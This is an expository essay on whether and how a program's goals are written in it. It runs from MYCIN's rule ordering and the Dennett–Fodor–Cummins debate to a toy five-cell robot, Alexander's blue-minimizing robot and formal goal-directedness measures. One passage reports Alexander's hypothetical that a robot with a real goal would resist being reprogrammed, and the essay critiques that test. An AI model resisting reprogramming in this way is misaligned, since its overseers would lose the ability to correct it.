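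The computer scientist William Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article from 1983, describes what happened when he tried to use MYCIN to teach medical students. The students needed to learn in what order to consider things, and MYCIN could not explain its order. One of his examples is a rule about alcoholic patients, slightly shortened here:

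```
IF    1. the infection is meningitis,
      2. only circumstantial evidence is available,
      3. the meningitis is bacterial,
      4. the patient is over 17 years old, and
      5. the patient is an alcoholic,
THEN  there is evidence that the organism is
      diplococcus-pneumoniae (.3) or e.coli (.2).
```

All five conditions have to hold, so the rule supports the same conclusions from the same facts whatever order they are in. But MYCIN checks them from top to bottom, so clause 4 keeps it from asking a doctor whether a small child drinks. If someone moved clause 4 to the end, MYCIN could ask that question.

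The order of clauses 1 and 3 also makes MYCIN determine whether the patient has meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial. Clancey traced the order of the goals through the whole rule set and found the same pattern, with the program establishing that there is an infection, then what kind it is, and only later which bacteria might be responsible. Working from general categories to specific ones is a reasonable way to make a diagnosis, and the people who wrote the rules built it into the order of the clauses. No goal or rule in MYCIN states this strategy, and the program didn't even contain the statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

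Other parts of the order had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, and people had numbered the rules in the order they entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholic rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was 543. A student watching the questions could not have distinguished this accidental order from a deliberate strategy.

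In a few cases, the order affected the diagnosis as well as the questions. Rule 86 applies when nothing is known about whether an organism can grow in the presence of oxygen and the culture is more than two days old. It concludes that the organism may belong to one of two types, because some organisms take a long time to grow. MYCIN tries this rule only after all the ordinary rules for the same goal, so "nothing is known" means that those rules have reached no conclusion. If the program tried Rule 86 first, with the goal and the rule's wording unchanged, nothing would be known yet, and the rule would apply to every culture more than two days old, whatever the other evidence showed.

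Clancey later helped rebuild the system as NEOMYCIN, which has separate rules for strategy. One of these rules has the program pursue unusual causes of a disease. It comes after the rule for common causes, and a note in the system marks that order as deliberate. Working out the purpose of the old clauses took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote them.

Ten years after the original article, Clancey was less sure what it meant to call the order of clauses implicit knowledge (*Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, 1993). A programmer could put the age clause before the alcoholism clause, or write a separate rule that a patient under 13 is probably not an alcoholic. MYCIN doesn't understand what alcoholism is in either case, so Clancey asked in what sense the separate rule makes the meaning more explicit. He still thought it was important to separate strategy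 from medical facts.

His doubt is about understanding, but there is still a practical difference. If the age limit is a separate rule, anyone who wants to change it can edit that rule once. If the limit exists only as clauses in many rules, they have to find every rule that mentions alcohol and work out which of its clauses are there to prevent a silly question.

### Where the goal stops and the rest begins

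It is easy to move parts of a program across the line between the goal expression and everything else. The programmer could store the robot's search limit and its default move in memory:

```
MEMORY
  (AT ROBOT 3)
  (GOAL (AT ROBOT 5))
  (LIMIT 1)
  (DEFAULT LEFT)
```

If the program reads these lines whenever it plans, the robot behaves exactly as it did when the limit and the default were part of steps 2 and 3. In the version with the target written into the planner, the goal moved the other way, from memory into the program.

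Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, argues in a footnote to *Computational Reflections* that the line between program and data comes from how we interpret the machine, not from the machine itself. Suppose we divide a computer's memory into two parts and call one the program and the other the data. Changing either part while keeping the other fixed is likely to change the computer's behaviour. We describe a change to the data as running the same program on different data, and a change to the program as running a different program on the same data. Smith calls these descriptions "acts of external interpretation" that the patterns of bits alone do not support.

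If he is right, nothing in the bits alone makes one line of the robot's memory its goal and the other lines settings of its planner. All of them are patterns that affect the motors. But we can learn more by changing each line and running the robot from every cell. When the limit is 4, changing the GOAL line changes where the robot stops, whichever cell it starts from. Changing the LIMIT line from 4 changes which starting cells lead to the cell written in the GOAL line. The DEFAULT line matters only when the search fails. We would get the same three results if the programmer renamed any of these items or moved them into the planner.

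Smith could reply that this also involves interpretation, because we chose to describe the robot's behaviour by the cell in which it stops. Someone who wanted to save the battery might care more about how long the motors run. It would matter most to her whether the robot rests in cell 5 or pushes against the wall in cell 1, and the limit and the default might seem more important than the goal line. Smith would be right that we choose the description, but once we have chosen one, the machine determines what each edit does, and we can be wrong about it.

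In the hospital planner, the goal is harder to separate from the rest of the program. The programmer could remove the classifier and instruct the language model to write the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. She could also keep the classifier and add the instruction, and then the risk of a lawsuit would influence both the proposals and the choice among them. Changing only the classifier or only the instruction would then redirect only part of the system. How much each change mattered would depend on the decision. The classifier might determine whether the surgeon operates but have almost no influence on where she makes the incision.

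## Can a program pursue a goal that is written nowhere in it?

In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) recalls the designer of a chess program complaining about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Beginners often make this mistake, which lets the opponent attack the queen with less valuable pieces and bring those pieces into play while the queen retreats. The remark helped predict the program's play, since an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many things, but none of them meant even roughly "I should get my queen out early".

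MYCIN's order of questions also followed a strategy that none of its rules stated, but the people who wrote the rules had built that strategy in. Dennett calls the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early emergent. The habit resulted from the program's computations but was not itself one of them. An observer who assumed only that the program wanted to win would have expected it to keep its queen back, so she learned something new from the designer's remark.

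### Does a goal need an item of its own?

Dennett used the story against the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that a person believes or wants something by having a sentence in an inner code, stored where it can function as a belief or a desire. Dennett thought this requirement was too strong. Suppose that hamsters make the choices recommended by Bayesian decision theory, which weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability. We could then predict a hamster's choices by doing the calculation ourselves. Dennett saw no reason why the hamster's brain would have to contain the formulas used in that calculation, and he did not believe that it would.

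When two people both believe that snow is white, Dennett thinks what they share is that an observer can predict both of them by ascribing that belief. If goals work the same way, a program that reliably brings its queen out early can have the goal of doing so even if nobody can find that goal in the code. Internal structure still matters, because only some structures can produce the right kind of behaviour. Dennett remarks that we couldn't think if our brains were as uniform as jelly. He denies only that the structure has to copy the sentences an observer uses.

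Allen Newell came to a similar position from engineering. In the General Problem Solver, which he built with Herbert Simon, each goal was a data structure. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) proposed a level of description above a computer's symbols and programs. At this level, a system has goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge, and it follows a principle of rationality, selecting an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. The description leaves out how the system stores its goals, actions and knowledge. The original five-cell robot and the version with the constant 5 in its planner are therefore the same at the knowledge level, although editing the goal line redirects only the original. Newell was less cautious than Dennett about the status of such descriptions, since he took the levels of a computer system to be real features of it, not just ways of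 looking at it.

In *The Persistence of the Attitudes*, the first chapter of *Psychosemantics*, Fodor (1987) quotes the story about the queen and concedes that it differs from the ordinary case of a belief that someone has never put into words. For example, we might say that a person believes some remote consequence of number theory because she would accept the proof if she saw it. The chess program, by contrast, already acts on its principle.

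Fodor also rejects the reply that the program at least states the more detailed rules that produce the habit. For any machine that carries out explicit instructions, there could be another that computes the same results with the instructions wired in. Some rules have to be wired in. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but asks Achilles for the rule that permits the conclusion. When Achilles writes the rule down as another premise, the tortoise asks for a rule that permits using that one, and so on. Fodor concludes that a computer with all its principles written down and none built in would be like a blackboard: "When you turn the thing on, nothing happens." If we moved step 2 of the five-cell robot's program into its memory as text, the robot would contain a full description of how to plan but would never move.

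According to Fodor, a machine must explicitly represent whatever its operations work on. His motto is "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The chess program computes over board positions, so it must represent them. It need not represent the rules that lead from one representation to the next, unless one of its steps is to consult them. No step in Dennett's program consults a rule about the queen, so the thought that the queen should come out early never occurs in the machine and causes nothing. Fodor says that such a thought can be ascribed to the program only derivatively. He compares this to calling the contents of the Charles River water, which is perfectly reasonable although only a pure sample is H₂O.

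By this standard, the five-cell robot's goal line is clearly a represented goal, because step 2 consults it. The robot preferred cell 2 when cells 2 and 4 both satisfied its goal, but that preference was more like the chess program's habit, because the planner never consulted anything that ranked the two cells.

Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, answered that he had never denied that talk about beliefs and desires is useful, but that its usefulness does not show that matching states exist in people's heads. He still recommended trying Fodor's hypothesis first, because it was the boldest. Biologists had learned a great deal by treating genes as discrete items, even though this picture later turned out not to fit the molecular details very well.

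For human beings, the dispute depends on facts about the brain that neither philosopher had. The two have less to argue about with a chess program. Both accept that nothing in the program states the rule to bring the queen out, and that ascribing the goal to it predicts its play. They disagree about whether a goal ascribed on that basis is a goal in the full sense. Neither explains what makes the program bring its queen out, which a programmer would need to know to stop it from doing so.

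### Four ways to bring out a queen

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a program he calls CHESS could come to have the habit of deploying its queen early. In the first, CHESS has a rule that in certain circumstances it should adopt the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early, when that piece is the queen, the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN will appear in memory early in most games. Cummins finds this case boring and sets it aside because the goal is still explicit. But an inspector could easily miss the goal, since it appears in memory during a game and not in the program itself.

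In the other cases, a system has information that none of its symbols express. Cummins calls one kind *control-implicit*. For example, a system that looks for faults in electrical circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction CHECK THE CAPACITORS, it has the information that the power supply is fine without needing to store it anywhere, because otherwise it would not have got that far.

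A chess program could bring out its queen in a similar way. Suppose CHESS checks its pieces from least to most valuable, moving on to the next only if it has found no acceptable move so far. The programmer might expect this to hold the queen back. But if she also designed the scoring to reward aggressive moves, with the later game in mind, the less valuable pieces will score badly in the opening, when aggressive moves are harder to make. CHESS will then get to the queen much too soon.

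*Domain-implicit* information depends on the surroundings as well. Cummins imagines directions to his house that give only left and right turns and numbers of intersections and houses to count. The directions don't state where he lives, and nobody could work it out without following them, in the streets or on a map. Given a second set of directions, to his friend Paul's house, nobody could tell just by reading the two sets whether the men live at the same address. Still, anyone who follows the directions to Cummins's house and ends up at the bus depot can fairly complain that the information was wrong.

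A chess program's opponents correspond to the streets in the directions example. Suppose CHESS uses poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them until CHESS can protect its knights only by moving its queen. The early queen moves then result from how these tactics interact with the opponents' play. Cummins remarks that in this case the goal is really the opponent's. The flaw is still in the program, in the same way that the location of his house is in the directions.

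The programmer might also have written the instruction IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN. In that case, Cummins says, the programmer believes that the queen should come out early, but CHESS doesn't. It executes the instruction as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. CHESS does represent the position of the pieces, because it stores that information and can use it as a premise in its reasoning. If CHESS runs on an ordinary computer, its program is also stored as a file, but that file is data for the interpreter that runs CHESS, not for CHESS itself.

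| Why the queen comes out early | What an inspector could find | A change that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS adopts the goal as it plays | DEPLOY THE QUEEN, in memory during a game | Rewriting the rule about the highest-rated piece |
| The order of pieces combines badly with the scoring | No statement of the goal | Rewarding aggression less in the opening |
| Opponents exploit poor tactics | No statement of the goal | Better tactics for the centre, or weaker opponents |
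| CHESS executes an instruction | The instruction, in the program | Deleting the instruction |

The four programs could look the same to an opponent. The control-implicit and domain-implicit versions have no operative goal expression for the early queen moves, so we couldn't make CHESS bring out a bishop instead by changing a word from "queen" to "bishop". Someone who knows what causes the moves can still correct these programs.

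A goal contained in an instruction is harder to classify. On Cummins's account, the five-cell robot with the constant 5 in its planner executes a rule about cell 5 but does not represent cell 5 as its goal. The constant is still an operative goal expression, since editing it redirects the robot. The distinction between executing a rule and representing a goal matters to Cummins because he is interested in what a program can reason about, such as whether two of its goals conflict. It matters much less for predicting what an edit will do.

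Cummins also shows how a system can lose a goal as it becomes more expert. A novice repairing an appliance wants to start it, knows that it won't start unplugged, and works out that she should check the plug. An expert system might contain only a rule to check the plug if an appliance doesn't start. It reaches that step faster, but without using the goal of starting the appliance.

### Tacit goals and what a program is for

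A *tacit goal* is a goal that a system's organisation serves although nothing in the system states it. "Serves" can mean that the organisation tends to produce the outcome, or that it exists for the sake of the outcome. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, takes the second, stricter reading. Roughly, a system tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to bring that outcome about, but no internal state whose function is to specify it as a goal. One of his examples is a fungus that strangles roundworms by forming a small loop around a worm that rubs against it. The fungus contains something that registers the worm, but apparently nothing that corresponds to wanting to eat it. Planets have no tacit goal of obeying Kepler's laws, because their motion has no function.

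Chandler counts the queen case as a tacit desire because he assumes that someone designed CHESS to bring its queen out early. But in the version he takes from Cummins, the early moves are a side effect of a scoring method meant for later in the game, so by Chandler's own definition that program has no such desire. If its designer had ordered the pieces and set the scoring to bring the queen out, the same code would have the desire, and no one could tell the two programs apart by reading them.

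### Compiling a goal into a circuit

Engineers sometimes produce tacit goals on purpose. Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, argued that classical planning is unsuitable for generating actions in a changing world. A robot that must react in real time can't stop to search for a plan, and its designers often can't describe the world fully enough to plan in advance. Her system, Gapps, does the reasoning about goals before the robot starts.

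The designer writes down the robot's goal and a set of goal-reduction rules for replacing a goal with simpler goals or with actions. Gapps applies these rules until it has a program that connects conditions directly to actions. An engineer can build this program as a digital circuit. On each cycle, the circuit receives information about the robot's surroundings and produces an action within a fixed time, because no search remains.

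For the five-cell robot, the goal would be to reach cell 5, and one of the rules could be that the way to reach a cell further to the right is to move RIGHT. Since no cell lies to the right of cell 5, the compiled program would need only one line:

```
  If the position is less than 5, move RIGHT.
```

AgentSpeak's interpreter also uses rules that break goals down into steps, but it keeps track of the current goals while the agent runs. With Gapps, the goal stays in the designer's files, which the robot does not carry. The 5 in the compiled line is a remnant of that goal. If we change the 5 to a 3, a robot that starts in cell 1 will stop in cell 3, but one that starts in cell 5 will stay there, because the compiled program no longer includes any way to go LEFT.

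A designer who wants to be able to redirect the robot later has to plan for that before compiling. She could give Gapps the goal of reaching the cell whose number a person last typed in, along with rules for both directions. The circuit would then have to store that number, and typing a different one would send the robot to a different cell.

### A robot with a table

We can remove the goal from the five-cell robot even more thoroughly by replacing its planner with a table:

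```
MEMORY
  (AT ROBOT 3)

PROGRAM
  1. Read the position sensor and update (AT ROBOT ...).
  2. Look up the current cell in this table, do what it lists
     and return to step 1.

       Cell 1: RIGHT
       Cell 2: RIGHT
       Cell 3: RIGHT
       Cell 4: RIGHT
       Cell 5: STOP
```

If nobody interferes, the robot with the table moves exactly as the original does. If someone lifts it from cell 4 to cell 5, it stays there, because it reads its sensor before every move. The original drove into the wall, so in this case the robot with the table behaves more like an agent that wants to be in cell 5.

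The difference appears when we try to change the destination. To send the original robot to cell 2, we replace one number. With the table, we have to change four of the five entries, to STOP for cell 2 and to LEFT for cells 3, 4 and 5. If we change only the entry for cell 2, a robot that starts in cell 3 still goes to cell 5. If we change only the entry for cell 3, that robot moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever.

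Each entry can be LEFT, RIGHT or STOP, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible tables. Only five of them bring the robot to a stop in the same cell wherever it starts, one for each cell in the row. The original robot's goal line can produce exactly these five policies, and a single edit to that line changes any one of them into any other.

Suppose someone bends the row into a ring, so that LEFT from cell 1 leads to cell 5, and puts a wall between cells 3 and 4. We correct the planner's rules for LEFT and RIGHT but leave its goal line unchanged. Starting in cell 3, the planner rejects seven sequences and then finds that LEFT-LEFT-LEFT leads through cells 2 and 1 to cell 5. The robot with the table keeps pushing against the new wall.

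The planner succeeds only because we corrected its rules. With the old rules, it would choose RIGHT-RIGHT every time and get no further than the table does. When the robot lost its planner, it lost a way to combine an unchanged goal with new information about its surroundings. The table contains the results of doing this once, for the old row.

We could repair the table by running the corrected planner once from each cell and copying down its first move. Boer and Sileno (2026), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, describe a similar step in chess, where a program that can search for good moves can also generate reliable examples for training a faster model. They add that going the other way, from an opaque learned model to an explicit representation, remains very difficult. Even our small table doesn't show what the new entry should be if someone adds a cell 6 at the right-hand end of the original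 row. If the robot is supposed to be in cell 5, the new entry should be LEFT. If it is supposed to be at the end of the row, the new entry should be STOP, and the entry for cell 5 should change to RIGHT.

### The blue-minimizing robot

The blogger Scott Alexander (2011) argues in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* that a robot of this kind has no goal. His robot carries a camera and a laser. It moves forward, sweeps the camera around and measures the colour of the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at the blue area and then moves on. Anyone watching would conclude that its purpose is to destroy blue objects. They might take it for a surgical robot that kills cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a weapon against terrorists in blue uniforms.

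Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a gray projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. To reduce the amount of blue, the robot would have to destroy the projector. It ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, and it does the same each time it enters the room. Next, someone fits a color-inverting lens over the robot's camera, so yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist, because nothing in its program is about lenses, and afterwards it shoots at yellow objects.

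He also imagines giving the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module can't read the robot's code and learns about the robot only by watching what it does, so it might well come to believe that its goal is to rid the world of blue. Even if we teach it how hologram projectors work, the robot keeps firing at the hologram, because the module has no influence on the laser. Once the lens is on, the module knows that it is shooting yellow things and can't understand why it no longer has the will to shoot blue ones. The module is part of the robot, but unlike SHRDLU it has no record of what led to each action, so it can only guess at its own goal as an outside observer would.

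Alexander thinks the robot isn't minimising anything, and that the goal of destroying blue things belonged to the people who commissioned it. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". One could still attribute a more precise goal to the robot, such as minimising whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except when there are holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding details to a formula until it passes through every data point.

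A commenter on the essay objected that the robot is a control system, like a thermostat. In the environment its designers had in mind, shooting at blue objects destroys them, so the robot keeps their number near zero, which the commenter considers its goal. If we put a candle next to a thermostat's sensor, the rest of the room gets cold, but we learn little from this about how the thermostat normally works. Similarly, the robot would fail against blue objects that a laser cannot harm, but this would not show that it had no goal.

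Alexander replied that a real goal should persist when circumstances change. A robot whose real goal was to kill terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because otherwise more terrorists would survive. The blue-minimizing robot would let anyone change its program. He accepted that it has a goal in the commenter's sense, and said he would restate his thesis as the claim that its goals are not "context-independent and reflective".

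Resistance to reprogramming is too strict a test. The five-cell robot, GPS and STRIPS would all fail it because none of them has a model of its own code, yet all three choose actions by consulting a stated goal. The hologram is better evidence for Alexander's view. A planner that had the goal of reducing the amount of blue and correct information about projectors would shoot the projector. The blue-minimizing robot has that information in its side module but cannot use it, just as the robot with the table could not use information about the new wall.

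### A planner with the wrong kind of world

Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory, proposed a variant in the comments on Alexander's essay. His robot behaves the same way, but it plans. It models the world as a two-dimensional grid of cells, each with its own colour, and predicts that any blue cell it shoots will turn some other colour. Its utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, gives negative scores to the existence of blue cells.

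This robot has an operative goal expression, because replacing "blue" with "red" in the utility function and in the prediction about shooting would make it shoot at red things. But it does no better with the hologram. Its model predicts that a shot will change the colour of the blue cell. The shot passes through, the cell stays blue, and the model makes the same prediction about the next shot. Teaching the robot about projectors would require a different kind of model, because a grid of coloured cells cannot represent a gray machine that produces blue light somewhere else.

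Dai asked what Alexander's robot "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. He was responding to the suggestion that the robot differs from people because it doesn't choose its actions for their consequences. Dai agreed that people choose their actions at least partly for their consequences, but doubted that this makes it much easier to say what people want.

One commenter answered that the robot wants to take whichever action will leave the fewest blue cells according to its current model, and that this rule probably doesn't match any coherent set of preferences about the real world. This accurately describes how the program works, but it leaves open what would count as success in the room with the projector. Another commenter thought the robot could just as well alter its camera to see less blue. The robot Dai describes couldn't plan this, because its model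 contains no camera.

The five-cell robot has a milder form of the problem. If its sensor wrongly reports cell 5 when the robot is in cell 4, it will stop in cell 4, and (AT ROBOT 5) will be true in its model. But each cell in that model corresponds to one cell on the floor, so we can say what went wrong and recalibrate the sensor. Recalibration wouldn't tell us whether a blue cell in Dai's grid corresponds to a blue object or to blue light reaching the camera. With ordinary objects, the distinction makes no difference, because destroying a blue object also removes the light it reflects. In the room with the projector, a robot supposed to destroy blue objects should leave everything alone, and one supposed to get rid of blue light should shoot the projector. Dai's robot does neither, and we can't tell which it should have done by reading its utility function, which is defined only in terms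 of cells and colours.

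## Can a goal be read off behaviour alone?

Dennett left observers to judge when the intentional stance is worth taking. Several researchers have since tried to replace that judgement with a calculation. Using only a record of a system's behaviour, they calculate how much better a goal predicts that behaviour than some rival description does.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing an object that moves around a grid. A *device* reacts to its immediate surroundings by a rule, while an *agent* chooses actions that serve a goal. For each possible device, they calculate how probable the observed moves would be, and they average these probabilities to get a number *D*. They do the same for the agents to get *A*. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

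P(agent | moves) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

In the experiments, a device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead. The grid contains four coloured balloons, and an agent heads for one by a shortest path, making errors at an unknown rate. The following table gives a score for describing some of the movements in each way. The score is minus the natural logarithm of *D* or *A*, so a lower score means a better prediction.

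| Movement | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the object that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of about 6.9 corresponds to odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The object that takes a detour also counts as an agent, because a device would have been even less likely to end up at the balloon.

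The calculation gives a 92% probability that the random object is a device, but we learn little about the object from this, because both descriptions predict its moves poorly. Giving each of the four directions an equal chance at every step would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The result for the wall-follower depends on which goals the calculation includes. Its goal could be described as avoiding walls, but the only goals on the list are balloons.

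Whether an object counts as an agent or a device can also depend on how an agent is defined. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, an object heads for a balloon and then turns towards another. It scores 92.1 as an agent with a single goal and 64.5 as a device. A lower score means a better fit, so it counts as a device. If agents are allowed to change their goals occasionally, the agent score falls to 30.3 and the object counts as an agent.

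We can learn nothing about how an object works from a high probability that it is an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

We can try the method on the five-cell robot. Suppose it starts in cell 3 facing right and moves RIGHT twice, and the only possible goals are cells 1 and 5. Both times the cell ahead is empty, so a device has the same probability *p* of moving RIGHT at each step. If all values of *p* are equally likely, the average probability of two RIGHTs is ∫₀¹ *p*² d*p* = 1/3. The average is also 1/3 for an agent that heads for cell 5 and makes errors at an unknown rate. The two moves are therefore not evidence for either a device or an agent.

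The robot's moves don't even favour cell 5 over cell 1. An agent that wants to be in cell 1 and makes an error at every step would also move RIGHT twice, and its average is also 1/3. On a grid with four directions, constant error predicts a particular path less well, because the agent usually has several wrong moves to choose from. To favour cell 5 in the row, we have to assume that frequent errors are unlikely, and nothing in the robot's moves supports that assumption.

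### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well one particular goal predicts a system's choices. They express the goal as a utility function *U*. For every average utility that a policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a family of policies that runs from the worst possible performance through random behaviour to the best. *Entropy* is a measure of randomness, so they call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For a system with policy π, it is

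MEG(π) = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( ln *q*(action | situation) − ln(1/*k*) ) ]

Here *q* is a member of the family, *k* is the number of actions available, the sum runs over the system's choices, and E is the average over what the system does. The formula measures how much better the family's best predictor of the system does than a guess that treats all actions as equally likely.

Suppose the five-cell robot starts in cell 3 and chooses freely between LEFT and RIGHT twice, and *U* is the number of the cell where it ends up. Each RIGHT adds one to *U* and each LEFT subtracts one, so the family consists of the policies that move RIGHT with the same probability *p* both times.

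- If the robot always moves RIGHT, the best predictor has *p* = 1. Each choice contributes ln 1 − ln(1/2), or 0.69, and the total is 2 ln 2, about 1.39. No system that makes two binary choices can score higher.
- If the robot moves at random, the best predictor has *p* = 1/2. This is the same as guessing, and the total is 0.
- If the robot moves RIGHT 80% of the time, the best predictor has *p* = 0.8, and the total is about 0.39.

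A robot that always moves LEFT also scores 1.39. It ends up in cell 1, the worst result *U* allows, but the predictor with *p* = 0 predicts both moves correctly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the measure is meant to show how unlikely a system's performance is to be accidental, and consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. They mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. Without that change, a high score can mean that the robot either pursues or avoids the stated outcome.

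Perfect success does not guarantee a high score either. Suppose *U* is 1 if the robot ends up back in cell 3 and 0 otherwise, and the robot always moves RIGHT and then LEFT. It succeeds every time but scores only 0.69, because half of the possible sequences end in cell 3. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small simulated world with a cliff, where the score of the best policies fell when they enlarged the goal area.

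Another version of the measure searches for whichever utility function best predicts the system, and its score stayed high. The policies went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted them better than the real one. The measure would likewise give only cell 2 as the goal of the robot whose goal line allowed either cell 2 or cell 4.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a measure that is easier to compute. They ask how much more likely a policy is to result from optimising for a randomly chosen reward than from choosing a policy at random. We can work out a simplified version for the robot with a table. A random choice among the 243 possible tables has a 1/243 chance of picking the one that leads to cell 5. If we instead put a reward in one of the five cells at random, subtract a little reward for every attempted move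 and choose the best table, the chance of getting that same table is 1/5. The ratio is about 49. Larger systems have too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate the ratio.

### How many goals fit one policy?

If we don't restrict the list of possible goals, we can attribute one to any system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a system by an imagined environment that includes a success signal. The environment represents the beliefs we attribute to the system, and the goal we attribute to it is to make success as probable as possible. Any environment in which the system's behaviour would be optimal is a permissible description. Even a robot that tosses a coin before each move can be described this way, because we can imagine an environment in which success does not depend on what it does. Every other robot would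 also be optimal in that environment, so we learn nothing about this robot from the description.

Some descriptions are specific enough to have only one optimal policy. McGregor and colleagues show that a system can be singled out in this way exactly when it is deterministic. The robot that always moves RIGHT therefore has a description that fits no other robot, but other descriptions also fit this robot. It may want to be in cell 5 and know its way around, or it may want to be in cell 1 and believe that RIGHT leads there. Earlier work also interprets a machine's internal states as beliefs, and Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo extended that work to goals. According to McGregor and colleagues, the conditions for a consistent interpretation of this kind are fairly weak, and there is never just one such interpretation.

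*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a related result for an observer who knows the environment and the complete policy. It treats a planner as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer has to work out both the planner and the reward from the policy alone.

For the five-cell robot, let π be its policy of moving RIGHT in cells 1 to 4 and staying in cell 5. Let *R* be a reward of 1 for cell 5 and 0 for the other cells, and let *p* be a planner that takes the shortest way to the cell with the highest reward. Then all of the following pairs produce π:

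1. **A rational planner with reward *R*.** By definition, *p*(*R*) = π.
2. **An anti-rational planner with reward −*R*.** Let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function and then plans as *p* does, so that −*p*(*X*) = *p*(−*X*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.
3. **A fixed policy with reward 0.** Let *c* be a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Then *c*(0) = π.

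So the robot may like cell 5 and choose well, dislike cell 5 and always do the worst thing by its own standards, or want nothing and move out of habit. It would make the same move in every cell in all three cases, so watching it move cannot show which is true. Since *c* returns π for every reward function, the robot's behaviour is compatible with any reward.

We can't identify the intended account by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. We can turn the first pair into the second by adding two minus signs, and get the third by running *p* on *R* and storing the result. Both steps take very little code in any reasonable programming language, so the unintended pairs are always about as simple as the intended one, or simpler. The robot's whole policy fits on one line, "If the position is less than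 5, move RIGHT", which is shorter than a planner and a goal. If we preferred short descriptions, we would conclude that the robot has no goal, although its planner does use one.

Watching the robot in more surroundings doesn't identify its goal, because we can construct the same three pairs for its policy in all of them. It does change how we would write the third pair. If the robot can cope with rings and new walls, the shortest description of its fixed policy is probably the planner with cell 5 built in. Formally the reward is still 0, but the description now contains everything we need to predict where the robot will go.

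The minus signs are not very troubling for a program either. Many programs choose the option with the lowest score, which engineers call a cost, and an inspector can read in the code whether a planner maximises or minimises. The ambiguity does more harm when someone wants to help an agent whose workings are hidden. A helper who believes the first account will carry the robot to cell 5, while one who believes the second will carry it away. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the observations.

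People often agree when they judge what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared "normative assumptions", such as beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. The results of Orseau and MacDermott also rest on such assumptions, since both limit how an agent can depart from the best choice.

### Stated goals and pursued goals

In *Goals and Meta-Goals* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguishes a system's *explicit* goals, which it believes it is pursuing, from its *implicit* goals, which it seems to an observer to be pursuing. For example, at his first company, Webmind, he thought he gave roughly equal weight to making money and building advanced AI. Looking back, he thinks his actions gave about 70% of the weight to AI and about 30% to money.

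The 70 and 30 depend partly on how we interpret what he did. He says that he often did AI research while persuading himself that it would also make money, and that nobody in the dot-com boom really knew how to make any. We could say that he cared more about AI and acted accordingly, or that he cared about AI and money equally and was wrong about what would make money. Both accounts fit his behaviour, so the choice between them depends on how much error we are willing to attribute to him.

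Goertzel's explicit goals also differ from goal expressions because they are part of a system's picture of itself, and the five-cell robot has no such picture. Its goal line directs its movements without describing them. Goertzel agrees that we could model almost any behaviour as an attempt to maximise something, but he would do so only where the model is simple and natural. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that this criterion alone cannot pick out the right goal.

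### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections concern a mouse looking for cheese, an example they take from MacDermott and colleagues.

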